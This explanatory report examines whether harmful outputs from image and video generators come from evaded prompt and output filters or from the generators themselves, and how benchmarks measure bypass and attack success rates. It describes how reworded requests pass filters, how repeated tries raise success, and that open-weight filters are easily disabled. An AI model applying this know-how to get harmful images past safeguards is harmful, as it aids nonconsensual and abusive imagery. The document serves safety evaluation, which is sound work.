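# Do harmful outputs from image and video generators come from evaded filters or from the models themselves?

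## Where a harmful image or video can come from

AI image and video generators are programs that turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a short video. Developers train them on large collections of captioned images and videos, and the best results now pass for real photographs or footage. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Google's Veo and the image tool inside ChatGPT. People have used such tools to make sexual images of real people without their consent, scenes of gore, hateful caricatures and faked news events.

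A harmful image can result from a filter failure or from a generator that readily produces such images with nothing to stop it. Commercial services usually surround the generator with filters, and a request or an image may get past one that should have stopped it. Often both causes contribute, because a harmful image reaches the user only if the generator can draw it and no filter stops it. The finished image looks the same whatever the cause, so finding the cause requires testing the parts of the system between the request and the image.

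### From request to picture

*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, describes a complete system as having a prompt checker, a generator and an image checker. The user receives an image only if both checkers approve.

The prompt filter checks the user's prompt before the generator runs. The simplest filters search for banned words, while others use a classifier or language model to judge the prompt as a whole. If the filter blocks the prompt, nothing is generated, so a blocked prompt gives no evidence about what the generator would have produced.

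A request that passes goes to the text encoder, a neural network that converts words into long lists of numbers. The generator receives only these numbers, so any meaning the encoder fails to capture cannot affect the picture. According to *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original Stable Diffusion uses CLIP as its encoder, which learned to match pictures with their captions, and Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5, a language model.

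The model then generates the picture. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) treats a picture of height H and width W as an array of H × W × 3 numbers, one intensity for each of three colours at every point. Generating a picture means drawing one such array at random from a probability distribution in which arrays that look like a red bicycle in the rain are likely and others are not. Nobody can write that distribution down, so developers use training images in its place, which is the basic reason a model's output resembles those images.

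A flow model draws its sample by starting from an array of pure random noise and moving it in small steps. At each step a neural network computes a velocity, meaning a direction and a speed of change for every number in the array, and the program applies it:

$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,u(x_t, t, c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the half-formed picture at time $t$, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished picture), $h$ is the step size, $c$ is the encoded prompt and $u$ is the network. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains $u$ intuitively as pointing towards the average of all the clean images consistent with the noisy one and the prompt. At the start, almost any picture of a bicycle is consistent with the noise, so the average is a blur and the step settles only the broad layout, while later steps fill in the spokes and raindrops. Most systems run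 these steps on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

Diffusion models also turn noise into images, but their training is slightly different. Their developers add known amounts of noise to real images and train a network to remove it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the various formulations all rely on a learned velocity field that carries noise to data. A flow model's only randomness is in the starting noise, whereas a diffusion model can add more during generation. In both, changing the starting noise produces a different picture for the same prompt. Judging whether a model produces harmful images therefore means measuring how often it does so, and a single picture is little evidence of that.

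Most systems use classifier-free guidance to make the picture follow the prompt. *Taming Text-to-Sounding Video Generation via Advanced Modality Condition and Interaction* (2025) explains that the guidance scale sets how strongly this method steers generation towards the prompt. The sample code on the public page for *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' image model with 32 billion parameters, uses 50 steps and a guidance scale of 4, with a remark that 28 steps can be a good compromise. Anyone who tests a generator has to keep such settings constant and report them, because they change the picture even when the prompt and the noise stay the same.

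The output filter comes last and inspects the finished picture. *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion's filter, which uses CLIP to convert the picture into numbers, compares them with those for a set of unsafe concepts, and obscures the picture if it finds a match.

Hosted services add more layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request before it goes to the image generator, and a second model that checks all text and images entering the generator, then checks the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had designed to provoke violations. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of prompts ended in a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image on the user's screen. In that 1.09%, the model made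 the image and every filter passed it. The 21.9% combines requests blocked before generation with images blocked afterwards, so it does not measure how often the model would have drawn something harmful.

### Language models that draw, and video

A multimodal language model, which handles pictures as well as text, brings reading the prompt and drawing the picture closer together. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts these models into three designs. Chameleon and Emu3 treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, units comparable to words, and predict them one after another, as a chatbot predicts text. BAGEL runs text and pictures through a single network but uses diffusion to produce the image. In Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, a vision-language model reads the prompt and passes its internal numbers to a diffusion generator. The categories "diffusion models"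 and "multimodal language models" therefore overlap. Many multimodal language models also turn noise into pictures, and they differ from other diffusion models in how much language understanding they apply to the prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents this as the advance over the company's earlier DALL·E 3 series, because a generator inside the language model can use everything that model has learned.

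Models that understand prompts better also fulfil more harmful requests. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, gave several models a crude slang remark about a run-down place. Two multimodal language models, Janus and VILA-U, produced images of decayed and filthy surroundings, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 depicted the words literally. The team then translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese. On average, 24.3% of VILA-U's images were unsafe. Both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored zero because they could not understand Chinese and returned damaged or unrelated pictures, so their scores are not evidence of safety.

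Holderrieth and Erives represent a video as the same kind of array with an added time dimension, so T frames take T × H × W × 3 numbers. A sequence of frames can be harmful even when each frame is harmless by itself, which Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call temporal risk in *T2VSafetyBench*. For example, a billboard might show two harmless groups of letters one after the other that together spell a swear word. The harm can also lie in a continuous action, or in one object that gradually turns into another. Even an accurate image filter will miss these harms if it examines frames one at a time.

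### What open weights change

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets inside the network $u$ and the text encoder. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as open-weight if anyone can freely download its weights. The filters are separate programs that run before and after the generator, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run them too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such filters can be very valuable to release alongside a model but are trivial for its users to disable.

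Black Forest Labs supplies prompt and output filters in the same repository as FLUX.2 [dev], but the short sample code on the model's page generates and saves a picture without calling any filter. NVIDIA's catalogue page for a smaller related model, *flux.2-klein-4b*, leaves content filtering, abuse monitoring and access control to the user.

Every copy of a model's weights contains what the model learned in training. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a classifier to block sexual images, which anyone who downloaded the system could switch off. The company had trained the model on LAION-5B, a weakly curated collection of web images that included a substantial amount of pornography, and what the model learned from those images stayed in its weights. Versions of the model became effective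 tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 four months earlier as a hosted service, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make such images at scale. OpenAI had filtered the training data, prompts and outputs, and had kept the weights to itself, so any or all of these measures could explain the difference.

Training can also make the model itself less likely to produce harmful content. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) distinguishes filters from internal defences, which steer generation away from unsafe content or fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it loses unsafe concepts. Black Forest Labs reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that this kind of fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of its FLUX.2 models, in tests on sexual images of real people and of children.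 An outside firm, Cinder, ran the tests for the company, and human reviewers classified the results. The percentages are relative, so they do not show how often the released models still fail. Safeguards trained into a model are harder to remove than a filter, but Casper and colleagues note that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

### Filter evasion and generation tendency

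The two causes are filter evasion and generation tendency. Filter evasion means that a harmful request or output passes a filter meant to stop it. It need not be deliberate, so a plain request that the filter fails to recognise also counts. Generation tendency is how often the model, with no filter attached, produces harmful content for a stated set of prompts. Leng and colleagues measured it by switching off all external safety mechanisms, having each model make ten pictures per prompt, and recording the share that a classifier judged unsafe. Such a figure means little without the set of prompts, because how often a model produces harmful content can vary greatly from one set to another.

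The prompts differ mainly in how much of the harm is already in the request. With a direct request, the model may just draw what it was asked for, such as a boxer with a bloody nose. The model adds no harm of its own, and a prompt filter has a fair chance of catching the request because the words describe the harm.

The model supplies part of the harm when a request is borderline. For example, a prompt for two drivers in a heated argument after a collision hints at violence without asking for it, and the model returns a fist fight with blood on the road. A prompt filter strict enough to stop this request would also stop many requests for ordinary quarrels, so the output filter has to catch most of these cases. Testers can also disagree about whether a prompt hints at harm, and results for borderline prompts depend on how they settle that.

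A harmful image can also come from an ordinary request. For example, a user asks for a cook slicing onions and gets a cook with a badly cut hand. A prompt filter can't prevent this, because the prompt contains nothing harmful. If the service filters outputs and the image still reaches the user, the output filter missed it, even though nobody tried to evade the filter. The model produced the gore, most likely because of associations in its training data.

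The right fix depends on which of these has happened. A better filter helps only with filter evasion, and only where someone runs the filter. OpenAI can improve its monitor and change what every user of its service receives. Stability AI could not do the same for copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded. Black Forest Labs says that standard moderation can remove most, if not all, of the vulnerabilities that remain in its models, and its licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires filters or manual review. The company says it may approach known deployers at random to enforce this. Someone who runs the model at home is not a known deployer, and if that person leaves out the filters, only the model's weights limit what it will generate.

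## Separating the filter's share from the generator's

Before a harmful picture reaches the user of a filtered service, the prompt filter has to accept the request, the generator has to draw something harmful, and the output filter has to miss it. Multiplying the rates at which these things happen gives the harm delivered, as a share of all requests:

$$D = a \times g \times m$$

$a$ is the share of requests that the service accepts, $g$ is the share of accepted requests that the generator turns into harmful pictures, and $m$ is the share of those pictures that the output filter misses. With no filters, $a$ and $m$ both equal 1 and the generator receives every request, so $D$ is the generation tendency.

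A tester should keep the rates separate. Suppose, for example, that the tester sends a service 100 direct requests for harmful pictures, then 100 requests for the same content in less obvious terms.

| Invented figures | Direct requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ($a$) | 10% | 80% |
| Rendered harmfully, of those accepted ($g$) | 80% | 40% |
| Missed by the output filter ($m$) | 50% | 50% |
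| Harm delivered, filters on ($D$) | 4% | 16% |
| Harm delivered, filters off | 80% | 40% |

Rewording quadruples the harm delivered. A tester who saw only the 4% and the 16% might conclude that rewording had made the generator more compliant, yet the generator rendered the reworded requests harmfully half as often. The increase came from the prompt filter, which accepted eight times as many of them. With the filters off, rewording has nothing to get past, and the direct requests produce twice as much harm. (The bottom row assumes that the generator would have treated the blocked requests like the accepted ones, which a real test would have to check.)

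Real systems can behave in a similar way. In *VMDT*, a benchmark for video models, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording requests raised the share that got through Amazon's Nova Reel from 19% to 54%, but raised the share that produced harmful videos only from 8% to 11%. The four models without filters all produced less harm from the reworded requests than from the originals.

### What published rates measure

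In the simplest sense, the bypass rate is $a$. Potter and colleagues count a request as bypassing the safeguards only if the service refuses neither the request nor the finished video. In the invented example, the output filter withholds 4 of the 10 pictures that come from direct requests, so the bypass rate for direct requests would be 6% by this count instead of 10%. For the reworded requests it would be 64% instead of 80%. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting the layers separately. With one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 92.1% of the benchmark's control prompts passed the prompt filter, 91.4% passed the image filter and 83.6% passed both. In *SneakyPrompt* (2023), "bypass rate" means something closer to $D$, because the picture must also keep the content that the prompt was meant to produce.

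The harmful generation rate in *VMDT* is the number of harmful videos divided by the number of requests, including blocked ones. For a filtered service this equals $D$, and for a model without filters it equals $g$. A table that lists both kinds of system under one heading therefore compares $D$ for some with $g$ for others. Leng and colleagues ran into this problem when they added DALL·E 2, which OpenAI offers only behind its own filters, to their comparison. On one set of prompts it scored 4.3%, against 49% for the open-weight FLUX.1-schnell. They reasonably attribute the low score largely to OpenAI's filters, but they also count it as support for their finding that diffusion models are less prone to unsafe images than multimodal language models. The score can't support that finding, which is about $g$, because it also depends on $a$ and $m$.

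Neither the bypass rate nor the harmful generation rate is enough alone. *MMDT* (2025), an earlier benchmark that covers image models, found that reworded requests passed the safeguards more often but produced harmful pictures less often. Judged by the bypass rate alone, rewording would seem the greater danger. The lower harmful generation rate, taken alone, might suggest that the models were being cautious, but *MMDT* suggests that a model may instead return a harmless picture because it failed to follow a complicated request.

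The term "attack success rate" causes the most confusion, because researchers use it for almost any point in the sequence. With the invented figures, a study could truthfully report success as the share of requests that were accepted (80% for reworded requests, 10% for direct ones), accepted and rendered harmfully (32% and 8%), delivered to the user (16% and 4%), or rendered harmfully with the filters off (40% and 80%). Rewording therefore makes a request eight times, four times or half as successful, depending on the definition.

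Studies of language models show how large the effect can be. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight types of attack on three chatbots in several ways. One method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another used a language model as a judge and also required the answer to be specific and convincing. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by the first method and 2.7% by the second. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the chatbots and found that 31 only restated the request. The first method comes close to measuring $a$, and the second $a \times g$.

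Definitions also differ in how many tries they allow. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) computes two rates from the same set of pictures:

$$R_{\text{picture}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{i,k} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, b_{i,k}$$

$R_{\text{picture}}$ is the share of pictures that are harmful, and $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is the share of prompts that yield at least one harmful picture. Suppose a model makes ten pictures for each prompt, and 30% of all its pictures are harmful. $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is also 30% if three prompts in ten always produce harmful pictures and the rest never do, but it is about 97% if every picture has an independent 30% chance of being harmful.

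Leng and colleagues use the first kind of rate, with ten pictures per prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, use the second kind and count a prompt as successful if at least one of two pictures is risky. A model that scored 30% on the first measure would be expected to score between 30% and 51% on the second, depending on how evenly the harm is spread across prompts, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

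Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two attacks on a language model, which had scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring attack had 392 tries at each request, while the other had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries ($1 - 0.99^{392}$), so the two scores are weak evidence of which attack is better. The team then sent 160 unaltered requests to a similar model, 50 times each. Under one sampling setting, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. Much of the apparent effect of clever rewording may therefore come from asking many times.

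Repeating a prompt doesn't change the decision of a prompt filter with fixed rules, but the generator can produce a different image with each new seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). Suppose that, within each group in the invented example, every accepted request has the same chance of delivering a harmful image on each try. If a request counts as successful when at least one of ten tries delivers such an image, the success rate rises from 4% to almost 10% for direct requests and from 16% to about 71% for reworded ones. The prompt filter caps the direct rate at 10%. The reworded rate goes from four times the direct rate to about seven times, although neither the filters nor the generator has changed.

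### Running the test with filters on and off

To separate the rates, a tester must run both direct and reworded requests, each with the filters on and with the filters off. The tester starts from one list of harmful aims and writes each aim both ways, so that the two sets of prompts differ only in wording. Every prompt is run the same number of times, with the same list of seeds and the same settings. With the same prompt, seed and settings, the generator should produce the same picture whether the filters are on or off, so any difference in what reaches the user comes from the filters. A direct request and its reworded version will produce different pictures even with the same seed, but sharing seeds at least keeps differences in the starting noise from favoring one set of prompts.

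If the filters only block or withhold content, one round of generation can give both the filters-off and filters-on results. The tester runs every prompt with the filters off, then applies the prompt filter to the saved prompts and the output filter to the saved pictures. Leng and colleagues did this for an output filter. A detector of sexual and other unsafe images lowered BAGEL's average unsafe score on one set of prompts from 0.473 to 0.267, which implies that the detector missed about 56% of the harm. This method fails if the service also rewrites prompts or steers the generator away from unsafe content. Those measures change the picture itself, so the tester has to run the system both with and without them.

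For each picture, the tester should record whether the prompt filter accepted the prompt, whether the judge found the picture harmful and whether the output filter let it through. *FVH-Bench* (2026) usefully counts technical failures separately from safety refusals, so that a server error isn't recorded as a refusal. It also scores how closely each picture follows the prompt separately from how fully it realises the harm.

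The second refinement matters because a generator can fail to draw anything recognisable. Stable Diffusion 3.5 did this with Chinese prompts, and it can also happen with English ones. Leng and colleagues took 50 unsafe prompts from an internet forum and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned damaged images for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, so the unsafe words were not the main cause. Their classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. A later version that handles prompts better could lose this accidental protection.

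The same judge should score all four conditions, but even that does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is, on average,

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on them. Direct and reworded requests can differ in the same way, since a roundabout prompt may lead to pictures that are harder to classify. The tester should check the judge against human reviewers for each kind of request separately.

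A test with filters on also has a selection problem. The prompt filter decides which requests the generator receives, so the accepted requests are not a random sample of those sent. In the invented example, the service accepted 10 of the 100 direct requests and rendered 8 of them harmfully. The generation tendency for all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 90 blocked requests would have produced harm, to 98%, if all of them would have. The service accepted 80 of the 100 reworded requests and rendered 32 of them harmfully, so with 20 unknown the range is 32% to 52%. Because the two ranges overlap, it is impossible to tell from this data alone which kind of request the generator renders harmfully more often.

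An estimate of the generator's tendency to produce harmful output that uses only accepted requests can be too low or too high, depending on the filter. A filter that catches the bluntest requests may remove the ones that are easiest to draw, which lowers the estimate. A crude filter that looks for banned words may also block prompts that would have led to harmless pictures, which raises it.

The solution is to run the generator on the blocked prompts too, with the filters off. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. With a hosted service, only the company that runs it can, so outside testers have only $D$, perhaps $a$, and a range like those above. OpenAI's published results for ChatGPT's image tool combine blocked requests with withheld images, so outsiders have only this limited information about it.

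### What success without a filter proves

When a model with no filter produces a harmful image, evasion cannot be the explanation, however cunning the prompt, because there was no filter to evade. This partly supports the conclusion that the model is the cause. A study that tries elaborate rewordings on an unfiltered model measures how the model renders those prompts, but it does not test whether they would get past a filter.

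The same reasoning applies to a bypass rate of 100%. Potter and colleagues write that the open-weight video models they tested fail to recognise harmful queries, but they also report that these models have no mechanism for refusing or filtering anything. Without one, the bypass rate would be 100% for any set of prompts.

When a model without a filter produces a harmful picture, the request may have described all of the harm, so the result does not show that the model adds harm unasked. To test for that, a tester has to send ordinary requests and count the harmful outputs. Reworded requests cannot replace ordinary ones in this test because they can still ask for harm. Potter and colleagues wrote theirs to look harmless while keeping the harmful intent, so a violent video made from one of them was still requested.

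A test without filters also can't explain why a filtered service built on the same model still produces harmful pictures. In the invented example, the model produces a harmful picture for 80% of direct requests, but with the filters on, only 4% of requests result in the user seeing one. To explain those 4%, the tester needs to know why the prompt filter accepted the requests and why the output filter missed the pictures, and neither can be learned with the filters off. The service may also run a different version of the model or add its own instructions to each prompt.

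The reverse inference is safer. If a filtered service produces a harmful picture, some filter has let it through. But that is a filter failure only if the filter was meant to catch that kind of content. A nudity detector that passes a scene of gore is working as intended, and the gap is in the design of the service.

### Why the blame has no exact split

The service delivers 16 harmful pictures for every 100 reworded requests. Perfect filters would have prevented all 16, and so would a generator unable to draw such content. If each gets the blame for whatever its repair would prevent, each is 100% responsible, and the shares add up to 200%. A tester can scale this down to 50% each, or choose 70% and 30%, but these splits are conventions. No experiment could favour one over another, because every picture needed both a generator that would draw it and filters that let it pass.

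A change between two conditions can be split, because the rates themselves have moved by measurable amounts. In the invented example the harm delivered rose from 4% to 16%:

$$\frac{16}{4} = \frac{80}{10}\times\frac{40}{80}\times\frac{50}{50} = 8\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1$$

Acceptance multiplied the harm by eight, rendering halved it, and the output filter made no difference. These factors are the same whatever order the tester considers them in.

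In percentage points, the contribution of each change depends on which is counted first. If acceptance changes first, harm rises 28 points, from 4% to 32%, and the change in rendering then lowers it by 16. If rendering changes first, harm falls 2 points, and the change in acceptance then raises it by 14. Averaging the two orders attributes 21 points to acceptance and minus 9 to rendering, for a total rise of 12. The average is a reasonable convention for a report that must use percentage points, but the factors are easier to defend.

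The selection problem affects both versions of the split. Since $g$ covers only accepted requests, a looser prompt filter can change it by admitting a different mix of requests, even if the generator stays the same. A company that releases a new filter and a new model on the same day may see $g$ fall and credit the model. Running the old and new models on the full list of prompts, with the filters off, would show how much of the fall came from the model.

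## Choosing the prompts and scoring the outputs

Testing a model with its filters off measures its tendency to generate harmful outputs, but the result applies only to the prompts and the judge used. The judge is the person or program that decides whether each output is harmful. A different list of prompts or a different judge can double the result or reverse which of two models scores as more harmful.

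### Where the prompts come from

Zhang and colleagues compared their test set, T2I-RiskyPrompt, with five older ones. Two of these, Unsafe Diffusion and I2P, consist of real users' prompts from Lexica, a website that collects AI images and their prompts. For the video set T2VSafetyBench, Miao and colleagues took 2,325 prompts from VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts people had written for video generators. GPT-4 wrote another 1,230, and the remaining 845 came from automated methods for getting past safeguards. SafeSora comes from research on training video models on human preferences, and T2ISafety comes from a benchmark that also covers fairness and privacy.

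T2I-RiskyPrompt reuses sexual, violent and disturbing prompts from older datasets, including I2P, T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora. GPT-4o wrote most of the other prompts, which cover logos, cartoon characters and crime. Language models then rewrote every prompt to make the intended harm explicit.

| Test set | Origin of the prompts | Prompts | Perplexity | Risky share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
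| Unsafe Diffusion | Real users | 434 | 2,511 | 0.455 |
| I2P | Real users | 4,703 | 2,587 | 0.320 |
| T2VSafetyBench | Real users, GPT-4, automated attacks | 4,400 | 3,143 | 0.525 |
| SafeSora | Human-preference data for video | 3,488 | 1,891 | 0.551 |
| T2ISafety | Fairness, toxicity and privacy benchmark | about 70,000 | 2,613 | 0.512 |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | Older sets and GPT-4o, all rewritten | 6,432 | 86 | 0.741 |

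Zhang and colleagues calculated the last column by having eight open-weight models make one picture per prompt, always with the same seed, and measuring the share that two classifiers flagged. They used only the kinds of harm that all six sets cover (sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content) and only the test portion of a set where one was available. The T2ISafety figure is therefore based on 424 prompts rather than 70,000.

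Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Zhang and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of clear meaning, but it is at best an indirect one. People often write image prompts as strings of keywords, which have high perplexity even when the meaning is obvious. Text that another language model has polished will score low almost automatically.

I2P is still a useful test despite the gap between 0.320 and 0.741, because its prompts are close to what people actually type. Its score measures how often models turn such requests into something harmful. The prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt describe the harm explicitly, so its score mostly measures how well models draw harmful things on request. The choice of prompt set can change which model looks worse. On I2P, 34% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were risky, against 23% from the newer FLUX. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, the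 figures were 69% and 76%.

The way a team finds its prompts also affects how well filters perform on them. Miao and colleagues scored prompts from VidProM with Detoxify, a program that rates text for offensive language, and reviewed by hand those that scored above 0.8. This favours bluntly worded prompts, which are also the easiest for a prompt filter to catch. Borderline prompts in mild language would rarely reach the reviewers.

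The average score over a whole prompt set depends on its mix of categories. Nearly half of T2I-RiskyPrompt concerns copyright or politics, and a recognisable Toyota logo counts as much towards the overall score as explicit pornography. The balance between harmful and harmless requests also affects the average. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 safe prompts. One of the paper's models produced unsafe images for 18.3% of the unsafe prompts and 1.2% of the safe ones, or 16.6% overall. With equal numbers of each, the same model would have scored just under 10%.

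### Keeping only the prompts that worked

Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts and removed near-duplicates. They then ran the rest through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, with two seeds each, and discarded any prompt whose pictures did not show the intended harm. This left 6,432 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are also among the eight models the team later scored.

This biases the two models' scores upward. Suppose models A and B each produce harmful outputs for 50 of 100 candidate prompts, with 30 of those prompts in common. If a tester keeps only the prompts that produced harmful outputs from A, then A scores 100% and B scores 60%, although they scored the same on the full list.

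Some of that advantage is luck, because a prompt that rarely produces harmful images may have happened to produce one when the prompts were being chosen. Scoring with new seeds would remove this part, but Zhang and colleagues reused the two seeds they had used to choose the prompts. Some of the images scored for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX may therefore be the same ones used to choose the prompts. The rest of the advantage comes from what each model is good at drawing, and new seeds would not remove it.

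The size of the bias is unclear. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average of the eight models in the main test, which is consistent with the selection having helped it. However, CogView4 and HiDream were not used in the selection, and their risky shares also roughly tripled between I2P and T2I-RiskyPrompt. The clearer wording probably explains much of the increase, since newer models follow detailed instructions better. Models with similar training may also succeed on the same prompts, so the selection may have favoured them too.

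Selecting prompts this way is reasonable when testing filters, because an output filter has nothing to catch if a prompt never produces harm. To compare generators, testers should select prompts using models outside the comparison, or score each model only on prompts selected using other models. Publishing results for the rejected prompts would also help, since some may produce harmful outputs from a model unlike those used for selection.

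### How many tries count

Besides the mean over ten pictures and the "at least one of two" rule described earlier, a tester can make just one picture per prompt, as Friedrich and colleagues did in their main test, or ask for at least one of five. If every picture has the same independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the share of prompts with at least one harmful picture in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

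With $p$ at 30%, the chance of at least one harmful picture is 51% in two tries and 83% in five. The mean over ten pictures stays at 30%, because extra pictures only make that estimate more precise.

Some prompts are much more likely to produce harm than others, so extra tries add less than the formula predicts. The table compares three models that all score 30% on single pictures.

| How the harm is spread | One picture | At least one of two | At least one of five |
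|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 30% chance | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| Half the prompts have a 60% chance, half have none | 30% | 42% | 49% |
| Three prompts in ten always produce harm, the rest never | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Friedrich and colleagues measured how unsafe pictures were distributed across prompts for one of their models, generating 16 pictures from each of 256 prompts. About 16% of all the pictures were unsafe. If every prompt had that same chance of producing an unsafe picture on each try, only about 7% of prompts would have produced none in 16 tries. Instead, 57% produced none, 40% produced both safe and unsafe pictures, and 2% produced only unsafe ones. The formula would have badly overstated the effect of extra tries on this model.

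Seeds can also affect many prompts at once. When Friedrich and colleagues ran another model on all 10,000 prompts with different seeds, 13.5% of the pictures were unsafe with one seed and 19.9% with another. If the pictures varied independently, chance would rarely move the result by more than one percentage point. (The first row and first column of their results grid are identical, which looks like a copying error, but these two figures lie outside both.) A tester who uses only one or two seeds should therefore treat small differences between models as unproven, however many prompts they use.

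### Classifiers, vision-language models and people

Classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled pictures to sort new ones, need the fewest resources to score outputs. They tend to miss content their labels did not cover. Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used classifiers on pictures that people had already confirmed as risky. A detector aimed at sexual content caught 97.8% of the explicit sexual pictures but only 2.2% of the bloody ones. Q16, which looks for offensive content more broadly, caught 88.5% of the bloody pictures but only 10.5% of the explicit sexual ones.

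The shares of risky outputs in the first table also come from these two classifiers, and Q16 was used for everything except sexual content. Q16 caught only 21.4% of the pictures of illegal trade, so the shares probably miss much of that harm.

A vision-language model is more flexible because it takes instructions along with the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It recognised 71.0% of the risky pictures when they gave it a general definition of each category, and 91.8% when they gave it a description of exactly what to look for in each picture.

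The 91.8% covers only risky pictures, so a judge that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%, and the figure doesn't show how often the judge flags harmless ones. The descriptions in the judge's instructions also came from pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX had made, so the judge may miss cases where another generator depicts the same request in a different harmful way.

Human raters understand context better, but they are slow and expensive, and the work can distress them. Miao and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, warned them about the content and gave them a break every 20 minutes. At least three people watched each video in full. GPT-4 judged the same videos from one frame per second, or about three frames for a three-second clip.

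The correlation between GPT-4's judgements and the volunteers' was 0.826 on average. It was lowest, at 0.602, for disturbing content, perhaps because GPT-4 misses frightening content that has no blood. Two sets of scores can also correlate even if one is consistently higher. For disturbing videos from the generator Pika, GPT-4 put the unsafe share at 73.4%, and the volunteers put it at 97.8%. Across all categories, GPT-4 rated Open-Sora slightly less safe than Pika, while the volunteers rated Pika clearly less safe.

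Potter and colleagues showed GPT-4o ten frames from each video and reported that it agreed with human annotators 86% of the time. How good that is depends on how common harmful videos are. If people considered 10% of a service's videos harmful, a judge that called every video safe would agree with them 90% of the time. A tester should therefore report both the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, because overall agreement can be high even when one of these rates is poor.

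Friedrich and colleagues show that automated classifiers can flag very different shares of the same images. They trained one model on images left after a classifier had removed those it rated unsafe, then scored the same 10,000 outputs with four classifiers. Llama Guard 3 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker each flagged 9.2%, LlavaGuard 16.6% and ShieldGemma 19.3%. Part of the gap arises because the classifiers cover different categories. LlavaGuard's include weapons, disasters and emergencies, for example, which a checker for sexual content would not flag.

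Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.8% of the images that the team had collected for training, while the other three classifiers flagged between 1.2% and 2.4%. On the generated images, however, it tied for the most lenient. The disagreement between classifiers therefore can't be corrected by treating some as strict and others as lenient. All four still found that a model trained on the unfiltered collection produced more unsafe images. A comparison that holds under several classifiers is better supported than any single classifier's figure for how often a model produces harm.

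Damaged images cause scoring errors in both directions. Classifiers may pass unrecognisable images as safe, as happened with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Friedrich and colleagues also found that too much further training filled one model's images with visual faults that their judge flagged as unsafe.

### False alarms when harm is rare

A judge that works well on harmful requests can fail badly on ordinary ones, where almost every picture is harmless. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's pictures are truly harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful pictures, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it correctly passes 98% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 pictures:

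| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge reports a rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true rate of 0.5%, and more than four in five of the pictures it flags are harmless. It would report 2.0% even for a model that never produced anything harmful. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the reported rate would rise only to 2.9%.

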